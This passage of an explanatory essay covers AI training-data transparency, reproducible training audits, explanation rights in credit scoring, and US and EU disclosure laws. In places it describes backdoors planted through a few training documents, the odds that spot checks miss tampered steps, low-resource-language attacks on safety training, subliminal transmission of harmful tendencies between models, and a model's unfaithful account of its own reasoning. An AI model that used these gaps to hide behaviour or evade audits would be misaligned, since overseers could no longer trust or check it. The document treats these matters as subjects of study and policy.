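But weights contain no links back to the texts a model trained on, so researchers can trace what the model learned to particular texts only if both the weights and the texts are public (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026, *Tracing the Data Trail*). Access to the training data also helps in interpreting test scores, since a model may do well on a published test because it saw the questions during training. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, note that anyone can search open training data for those questions, whereas users of a closed model cannot tell whether its developer trained it for the test.

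In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

### From an answer to the training text

The Allen Institute for AI provides the weights, data and code for its OLMo language models, which allows experiments that weights alone would not. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes one in which researchers added new information to the training data and used saved copies of the model to track how it memorised and forgot that information.

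The institute also helped to build a tool that searches OLMo's training data for passages that match an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, report that it covers trillions of tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains the steps, using an answer about the singer Celine Dion:

1. The program splits the answer into tokens.
2. Starting from each word, it finds the longest passage that also occurs word for word in the training data.
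3. It adjusts the ends of the passages so that they do not cut words in half.
4. It discards any passage that lies inside a longer match.

One of the matches was "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". The search is fast because the program uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Each comparison halves the part of the index left to search, so a trillion positions require only about 40 comparisons.

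A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that a particular document caused the answer. If many documents contain the same phrase, the model might have written it without any one of them. OLMoTrace can also miss slightly altered text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Every new name interrupts the match, and OLMoTrace was much worse than another method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens.

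This kind of tracing requires the training text, which a developer can withhold and still call a model open source under the best-known definition. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published that definition, the Open Source AI Definition, in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the complete code for training and running the model. For the data, it requires only enough detail for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system", as quoted in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). JD Supra's *Opening up about AI* adds that this detail includes a complete description of all the data, and lists of what is publicly available or obtainable from third parties and where to get it.

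*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires a description of the training data rather than all the data, arguing that the stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. This is reasonable if the aim is to let others build similar models, but it does not help someone trace a particular answer to its source, because a description does not include the training text they would need to search.

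### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Even if a developer publishes everything, a second training run will normally produce slightly different weights. One reason is that computers store fractions with a limited number of binary digits and round the result of each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

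GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split them differently. Each training step computes a huge number of these sums and starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences in the results can build up.

Rounding can make a repeat of a training run give different weights. This does not matter much to someone who only wants a similar model, but it makes a developer's account of the training hard to verify, because undisclosed data could also have caused the difference. Even a small discrepancy could hide something important, since a few documents can be enough to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain trigger.

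### Open-1B

*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run without this ambiguity. The model has 1.61 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens from four public collections. Web pages made up 80% of the mix, code 12%, and mathematics and science 8%. Gensyn released the final weights, the full dataset, the training code, copies of the model saved every 100 steps, and a program for checking the run.

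Gensyn's software adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip, even if another order would be faster. Where chips handle numbers differently, it matches the least capable one. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, for example, so the software does the same on all other chips. Each random number depends only on a published starting value and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training texts does not depend on how many machines are in use. A training step should therefore give exactly the same result on a laptop as in a data centre.

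To check a step, an outsider does the following:

1. They load the saved state of the model and rebuild the exact batch of text for that step, usually about 4.7 million tokens.
2. Their computer does the work of the original 48 GPUs one after another and combines the results in the original order.
3. It updates the weights and calculates a *hash*, a short code that would almost certainly be different if even one digit had changed.
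4. They compare this hash with the one Gensyn published for the step.

If the hashes match, the declared text and code produced the declared result. Otherwise, something in Gensyn's account of that step is wrong.

The training run had 80,957 steps. At the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report, one of the original GPUs would take about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and almost two and a half years to repeat them all. They therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

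Spot checks would give only limited protection. If a developer tampered with one training step, volunteers who checked 1,000 steps at random would have about a 1.2% chance of finding it. If the developer tampered with 100 steps, the chance of finding at least one would be about 71%. Volunteers would have to check every step to rule out a backdoor that needed only a few documents.

Training took 48 GPUs nearly 28 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. In speed tests on the same machines, standard software was about five times as fast as the reproducible version, even without counting the time spent on hashes. At that speed, the whole run would have taken about four days.

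The extra cost helps explain why Open-1B is weak. Gensyn trained it on a tenth as much text as the Allen Institute used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on ten tests and answered 30% of a set of trivia questions correctly, while OLMo 2 1B averaged 31.9 and answered 50% correctly. To save time, Gensyn also used less precise numbers for much of the calculation, which made the model somewhat worse at predicting text than one trained with ordinary precision in a comparison run.

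Larger models perform far better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, Open-1B scored 25.9%, while Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model from 2022, scored about 68%. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of verification is affordable for a model of Chinchilla's size.

Open-1B removes the source of training-opacity in Søgaard's two-weight example, because anyone can look up the order of the data and repeat the calculation. But readers cannot tell from a list of 80,957 verified steps which texts the model learned a particular fact from, and the finished network is as inference-opaque as any other of its size.

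The audit also covers only pretraining, whereas the goblin habit in OpenAI's models came from later stages of training. Checking a habit like that would require the rewards and fine-tuning examples too. Auditors also rely on Gensyn's arithmetic library, which the company describes as proprietary.

### The limits of openness

Zingg and colleagues argue that it is misleading to compare open models to open-source software, as their supporters often do. Anyone can read open-source software, rebuild it and compare the result with the version they use. Exact verification of models has worked only for small ones, and it requires verifiers to use a lot of computing power. Even if outsiders could verify a leading model, its training data would be too large for anyone to examine closely enough to find a well-hidden backdoor. If someone did find one, the developer could plausibly blame whoever had put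 the text on the web.

Openness can also help attackers, who can see from published data which languages are rare in a model's safety training. Harmful requests in those languages are more likely to succeed. Publishing data also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue the developer over it, and Zingg and colleagues report that legal uncertainty has already reduced openness about data.

These are good reasons not to treat "fully open" as a guarantee of safety, but weaker reasons to keep data secret, since secrecy wouldn't make a backdoor any easier to find. Zingg and colleagues themselves list checks that only openness allows, such as retraining part of a model to see whether the result is roughly right. They do not recommend one level of openness for every purpose.

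Reading the training data may also fail to reveal what a model learned if another model wrote some of that data, as is common even for fully open models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then used them to train a "student" that had started from the same base model. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal much more often, although its training data never mentioned them. In another experiment, a teacher passed on harmful tendencies through numbers too.

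This can happen because the same weights contribute to many behaviours. In a simple example, a teacher model and a student model each have two weights that start at 0. For an input (a, b), each model's output is a times its first weight plus b times its second. The teacher's weights have since changed to 2 and 1. The student trains only on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher's output is 3. Training changes both of the student's weights equally, so they end up at 1.5 each. The student's output for (1, 0), which was not in its training data, therefore rises from 0 to 1.5, much closer to the teacher's 2.

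The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so it would help outsiders to know which model wrote the data. But they could read every number in the published dataset without finding any reference to owls, and if the teacher were a closed model, they could not examine its weights either.

### Private access for auditors

A developer can also let selected outsiders look inside a model without publishing it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than an API. Auditors who see only outputs may miss failures that rare inputs trigger, and they have little evidence about what causes the failures they find. With the weights, they can search for such inputs more efficiently, study the model's internal activity and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. Casper and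 colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, code and data. They suggest that companies could protect their secrets with confidentiality agreements, secure premises or software that lets auditors run analyses without receiving the weights.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a plausible but wrong account of how it adds numbers, which supports the argument that outputs are not enough to show how a model works. An auditor inside OpenAI could have learned more about the goblins than someone with open weights, by directly testing the reward behind them. Giving auditors private access also avoids releasing the weights to attackers or publishing copyrighted and personal data.

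The drawback of auditing a model under a confidentiality agreement is that everyone else has to trust the auditor. Zingg and colleagues point out that a model audited this way gets less scrutiny than one anybody can study. If only confidential auditors had been given access to the Clock network, for example, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could not have re-examined it.

Customers would also need to know that the API runs the model the auditor examined. Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that can certify which model it is running, but this works only if providers adopt it.

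## The explanation owed to a refused customer: Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria

A customer refused because of an automated score can usually learn less about the system than a user with API access, because the customer cannot try other inputs and see the results. European law gives such people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what that explanation must contain, in a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

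In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered the case of a customer identified only as CK. A mobile operator had refused her a contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a firm that sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to tell her how it had scored her. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything beyond what she already knew. It had sent her only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, which didn't fit the refusal.

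In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had broken the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The firm provided nothing more, yet the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the firm had done enough. CK challenged that decision too, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to list what she needed. The list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the answer. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

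The expert's list suggests that the firm used a *scorecard*, a simple model that adds up points for each factor. If so, the firm could easily have explained its method, and CK's obstacle was the firm's secrecy rather than a neural network that nobody understood.

### What the court required

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The CJEU reasoned that this right exists to let people give their side and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it. Even if the calculation is complex, a firm must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

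The word "actually" rules out an explanation that merely sounds right, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's schoolbook description of how it added 36 and 59. It also means that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why the result it showed CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

The court did not require the firm to hand over its algorithm. It held that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet the duty to explain, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that the Vienna court could instead accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

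Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A judge can examine the information without making it public.

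*Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the court's press release, points out that the CJEU interprets EU law but does not settle the underlying dispute. The Vienna court therefore still had to decide what CK would receive. Other firms did not have to wait for that decision. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services to draw its attention to the CJEU's ruling.

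### The company that buys the score

The mobile operator turned CK away, but it had bought the score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU had already dealt with this arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when SCHUFA's score was too low. The CJEU (2023) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it strongly. Otherwise, customers might not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency could reply that the bank had made the decision, and the bank generally doesn't have the information needed to explain the score.

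This puts the duty on the company best placed to fulfil it, but the operator still can't give its customer reasons that its supplier keeps secret. A court can order the supplier to disclose them, but a large neural network would remain opaque. The supplier can still change an applicant's data, run the model again and report the result, which is close to what the CJEU suggested.

### Several ways to reverse one refusal

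Such a report is a *counterfactual explanation*, usually defined as a changed version of the input for which the same model gives a different result. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) gives this definition, which goes back to a 2017 paper by Wachter and colleagues. In practice, people look for a small change that turns a refusal into an acceptance.

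Suppose an invented applicant earns €1,800 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has missed one payment. A scoring firm uses this formula:

score = 20 + monthly income in hundreds of euros + 3 × years at address − 8 × missed payments

Her score is 20 + 18 + 6 − 8, or 36. The operator requires 44, so she is 8 points short. Any of these changes would have been enough:

| Change | New score |
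|---|---|
| No missed payment | 44 |
| €800 more income a month | 44 |
| Three more years at the address | 45 |
| €500 more income a month and one more year at the address | 44 |

All four explanations are correct, but they are useful for different things. The first lets her contest the decision if the missed payment was a bank's mistake, and the second gives her a target. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a more troubling hypothetical case. A lender tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. The lender does not mention that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

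Algorithms that search for counterfactuals also produce very different results. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared several on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, a third changed all 14 features, including sex, and one found no counterfactual. *CEL* (2026) tested 14 methods on 18 datasets, and none was consistently best. Some methods found small changes that might describe a very unusual person, while others found more realistic people who differed more from the applicant.

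A counterfactual also doesn't show how the firm reached its decision. A second firm might reject everyone with a missed payment and accept everyone else. Both firms could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been accepted without the missed payment. At the first firm, €800 more income would also have been enough, but at the second no income would have helped. The applicant can't tell from the explanation which rule she faced. As *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) puts it, counterfactuals address what would need to change rather than why the model made the decision.

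The CJEU's suggestion is therefore hard to reconcile with its own requirement that the firm explain the principles it actually applied. A court could reduce the problem by asking how changing each factor would affect the result, which would have distinguished the two firms.

### When explanation methods disagree

Firms can also use *feature attribution*, which assigns each feature, or item of data, a share of the responsibility for the result. One popular method, SHAP, compares the applicant with a reference group. When the score is a simple sum, like the one above, a feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average.

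Suppose that applicants as a whole earn €2,500 on average, have lived at their address for five years and have missed half a payment. Those whom the operator only just accepted earn €1,900, have lived there for three years and have missed none. The applicant's score then breaks down as follows:

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those only just accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −7 | −1 |
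| Years at address | −9 | −3 |
| Missed payments | −4 | −8 |
| Total | −20 | −12 |

The main reason for her low score is the short time at her address in the first comparison and the missed payment in the second. Both comparisons use the same model, applicant and method, and the arithmetic is correct in both columns.

Different methods also give different results in practice, although people widely treat them as interchangeable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The paper adds that much of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods calculate different quantities. *GRANITE* (2026) identifies two main causes. Some features affect the result only in combination, so methods have to divide the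 credit between them. Others tend to occur together, as income and years at an address might, and methods differ in whether one feature gets credit for what it reveals about the other.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the tests for which explanation is right disagree as well. One test checks whether the stated reasons would be enough to support the decision on their own. Another checks whether the model's support for the decision falls when those reasons are removed. Suppose a firm refuses anyone who has a low income or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. "Low income" passes the first test because it would be enough for a refusal, but it fails the second because the missed payment would still lead to one.

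Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of an explanation can justify some choices of test over others. They examine the notices that US lenders must send to people they refuse. These notices have to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, which narrows the choice of test but does not settle it.

The reasons also depend on which model the firm chose. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used SHAP throughout to compare models that made identical predictions, across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the correlation between the models' feature rankings was below 0.5. The explanations may still have been correct, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways, as the Clock and Pizza networks seemed to do. But a customer who is told that her age counted most might have been told that her payment record did if the firm had bought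 a different model that made the same decision.

The most important reasons may be more stable than the rest. In models of credit card default in Taiwan, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the strongest and weakest features mostly kept their rank across models, while those in the middle moved around. If that holds elsewhere, a customer should trust the first reason listed more than the fourth.

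### Rudin's case for readable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should use models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes. A separate explanation cannot match a black box in every case, because if it did, it could replace the black box. Where the two differ, some people get the wrong reasons. Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. She finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data are in a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of convictions.

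Goethals and colleagues give the usual reply that real data are often too complex for simple models and that black boxes predict better. This is most convincing for images, sound and text. Unlike income, one of the 960 pixels in Pomerleau's steering network means nothing by itself, so a scorecard with points for each pixel would be no easier to read than the network's weights. A model can also be too large to read, as in Søgaard's example of a decision tree with a million branches. Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables of meaningful data, so the two positions conflict less than they first appear to.

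Her argument is strongest in cases like credit scoring. Hinns and colleagues note that retail banks have long used simple scorecards as standard, though by custom rather than legal requirement. Neither the GDPR nor the EU's AI Act limits how complex a model may be.

If the invented applicant were allowed to see the one-line formula above, she could work out every counterfactual herself and would not depend on the firm's choice of reference group. If Dun & Bradstreet did use a scorecard, CK could not benefit from its simplicity as long as the firm kept it secret.

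### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the AI Act gives affected people a separate right to ask the deployer of an AI system for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Annex III includes creditworthiness assessment, according to the law firm Cobalt. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, adds that the right applies even if a human took part in the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions.

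In a case like CK's, the mobile operator would owe this explanation. It could tell her that it refuses everyone with a score below 44 and that hers was 36, but it could not explain her score unless its supplier had told it more. Courts have not yet decided whether such an answer would cover the main elements of the decision. If it did, she would have to ask the scoring firm for the rest under the GDPR.

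Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the rules on high-risk systems. These rules now apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. It is therefore uncertain whether a refused customer can use Article 86 before December 2027. The GDPR right that CK relied on does not depend on this classification and is already available.

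## Laws requiring public summaries of training data: California and the European Union

CK could demand an explanation because a firm had used a score to make a decision about her. Two newer laws, one in California and one in the EU, require developers to publish a summary of their training data for anyone to read. Most developers disclose little about this data unless they have to.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

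The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers on their openness since 2023. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a specific piece of information, with notes on what counts as adequate disclosure. One, for example, requires a company to name its top five sources of licensed data. A company gets a point for each indicator it satisfies. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not.

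The average score was just under 41. IBM got 95, the highest score in the history of the index, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use the models and what effects that use has. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall overstates how much more secretive developers became. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, explains that the researchers also made several indicators stricter, so that companies would get credit only for useful information. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney were new to the index and scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the average would have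 been about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

Some of the decline was real, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

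The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies say so little about computing power that outsiders can't check exactly whether the models that used the most are also the least documented. The scores of DeepSeek and Alibaba show that companies that release their models' weights aren't necessarily open about anything else. On many of these topics, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure, and they suggest that governments consider intervening.

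### California's AB 2013

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2013 in September 2024, and its first deadline was 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the law's text. The law applies to anyone who designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use and makes it available to Californians, free or for payment. It covers systems and major updates released since the start of 2022.

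Retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does, so a company that adapts someone else's open-weight model may also have to publish a summary. The law has no exemption for small companies (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). It does exempt systems used only to protect security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft, and military or national security systems available only to the federal government.

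The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The summary has to cover twelve topics, which fall into four groups:

- **Origin.** The sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.
- **Contents.** The types of data and roughly how much there is of each dataset, and whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information.
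- **Use.** How the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or changed them, and whether it used synthetic data.
- **Dates.** When the developer collected the data and when it first used them.

Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that the datasets themselves stay private, as do the model's weights and architecture. The list doesn't include rewards either, so OpenAI could have met every item on it without mentioning the reward that favoured goblins.

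AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own. The state attorney general can enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor compliance. The law's effect therefore depends on how much detail the attorney general demands and can get, which is also the main issue in the first lawsuit against it.

### xAI v. Bonta

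xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, just before the law took effect. It then asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three constitutional arguments.

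xAI first argues that the law takes its property. In American law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. For example, it says any developer might train a model on court websites, but one that also thought of a less obvious source of legal data would have an advantage until its rivals found out.

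The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court recognised in a 1984 case involving Monsanto that this protection can cover trade secrets. AB 2013 offers no compensation. xAI argues that forced publication is an outright taking, because a trade secret is worth nothing once its owner can no longer keep others out. xAI also argues that it should win even if the court weighs the law's effects case by case, because it started developing models in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill.

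xAI's second argument is that the law violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people say things, including plain facts. xAI wants the courts to apply *strict scrutiny*, under which California would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. The company argues that the law would fail even a milder test, because consumers judge a model by how well it works and only competitors have the expertise to use facts about its data.

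This last point is weaker than it seems, because if a rival's engineers can learn something from a summary, so can the researchers, journalists and corporate buyers on whom ordinary consumers partly rely.

Finally, xAI calls the law too vague. The law doesn't define "dataset", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long. The company had already published a short disclosure, which it says reveals no trade secrets, but it feared that California would find this insufficient and demand more.

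### The refusal of an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning on speech and vagueness. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give the public information about a product. The First Amendment protects commercial speech less strongly than most other speech, so he applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary.

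Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. Someone with medical questions, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He also thought, on the evidence so far, that the list of twelve topics made the law clear enough.

But the judge did not rule that the law was constitutional. To get an injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and he saw only a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win on free speech grounds, because further evidence might show that high-level summaries hardly help consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to.

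The trade-secret claim failed for lack of detail. According to Mondaq, Bernal accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown how its own differed from its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI's own motion mentions that US courts often issue orders to protect training data during lawsuits, so the company could still try to provide the missing evidence in confidence.

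Mondaq adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries without apparent difficulty. This suggests that a developer can publish a summary without ruining its business. It is weaker evidence that a developer could safely publish the detail xAI objects to, because a summary can be general enough to reveal almost no secrets.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. Several groups filed briefs in support of the state. One of the most detailed is Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined.

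The brief compares the summaries to the ingredient lists that food manufacturers must publish. It urges the court to use an easier test than the one Bernal applied. Under this test, a state may require a business to publish facts about its product if the facts are uncontroversial and the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues for a relaxed standard.

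The choice of test could matter more than whether AB 2013 is upheld. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could undermine disclosure laws across the country. If courts applied strict scrutiny to every law that requires developers to publish facts about their models, they might uphold few of them.

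At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the three-judge panel appeared sceptical of xAI's case. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges cited recent Ninth Circuit rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

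Under the drug-pricing law, as the brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology explains, drug companies report to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. AB 2013 instead has developers publish the summaries themselves, so no agency screens them for trade secrets. This difference probably matters more for the claim that California is taking xAI's property than for free speech.

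As of 28 November, the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision. Its ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Bernal's court has paused the rest of the case until that ruling, and the law remains in force in the meantime.

### Article 53 of the EU AI Act

The EU's requirement is in Article 53 of the AI Act and applies to general-purpose models, which other companies build into many different products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) quotes the European Commission's description of the duties. Every developer of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with large-scale risks.

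Article 53 also requires developers to provide documentation to the authorities and to firms that build on the model, though they do not have to publish it. Like the mobile operator that bought CK's score, such a firm answers to its own customers for a system that somebody else made.

| | California's AB 2013 | Article 53 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians | Developers of general-purpose AI models |
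| What the public gets | A high-level summary on twelve topics | A "sufficiently detailed" summary that follows the Commission's template |
| What other firms get | Nothing extra | Documentation for those that build on the model |
| When the duty began | January 2026 | August 2025 |
| Who enforces it | The state attorney general, through the Unfair Competition Law | The Commission's AI Office, since 2 August 2026 |

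For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duty to publish a summary, and many developers seem to have taken advantage of this. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for published summaries and graded the five they reviewed. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI project, which got top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. As of March 2026, the researchers had found no summaries from leading developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about training data in other documents, far less than the law required.

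Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that if small teams can write a proper summary, wealthy companies can too. This convincingly answers complaints about the workload, but it doesn't address what a summary might reveal to competitors and to people who want to sue. Open-source projects have less to lose to competitors because they already share much of their work. Lawsuits can be expensive. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

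Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect AI models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It made its first formal requests for information that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and provide detailed summaries of their training data.

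So the change in August led to action, and it confirmed that many developers had ignored the duty for a year. But the figure of 30 leaves out any company without a summary that was already talking to the AI Office, so more than 30 developers may have lacked one. The figure also doesn't show whether OpenAI, Google or xAI has published an EU summary since March.

### Do summaries make models less opaque?

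A summary of training data cannot reduce inference-opacity, because it describes the data and not the network. It might reduce training-opacity a little. If Pomerleau had published a high-level summary for ALVINN, one entry might have read "camera images and steering directions from two miles of divided highway". The summary would not have mentioned the grass, so nobody could have used it to explain the swerve at the bridge. But a reader would have learned that the network was trained on only one short stretch of road, and might have hesitated to let it drive anywhere that looked different. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology give a similar example of a traffic model that is trained only on weekday commutes and will do badly at weekends.

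For this to work, the summary has to contain details that distinguish one model from another. Popular AI describes the summary OpenAI published for California. That summary groups the data for all the company's systems into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and it dates the start of collection to around 2018. This description would fit most large language models. By comparison, the transparency index gives credit for naming the top five sources of each kind of data.

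An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on a particular drawing will not find a list of works, since AB 2013 does not expressly require one. At best, as Popular AI notes, the summary might name a dataset and its collection period, which the illustrator could then investigate. The disclosure of whether the training data include personal information is similarly weak, because the answer will almost always be yes for a model trained on much of the public web. A yes would reveal more about a specialised medical or legal system, whose users might have assumed that it contained no private records.

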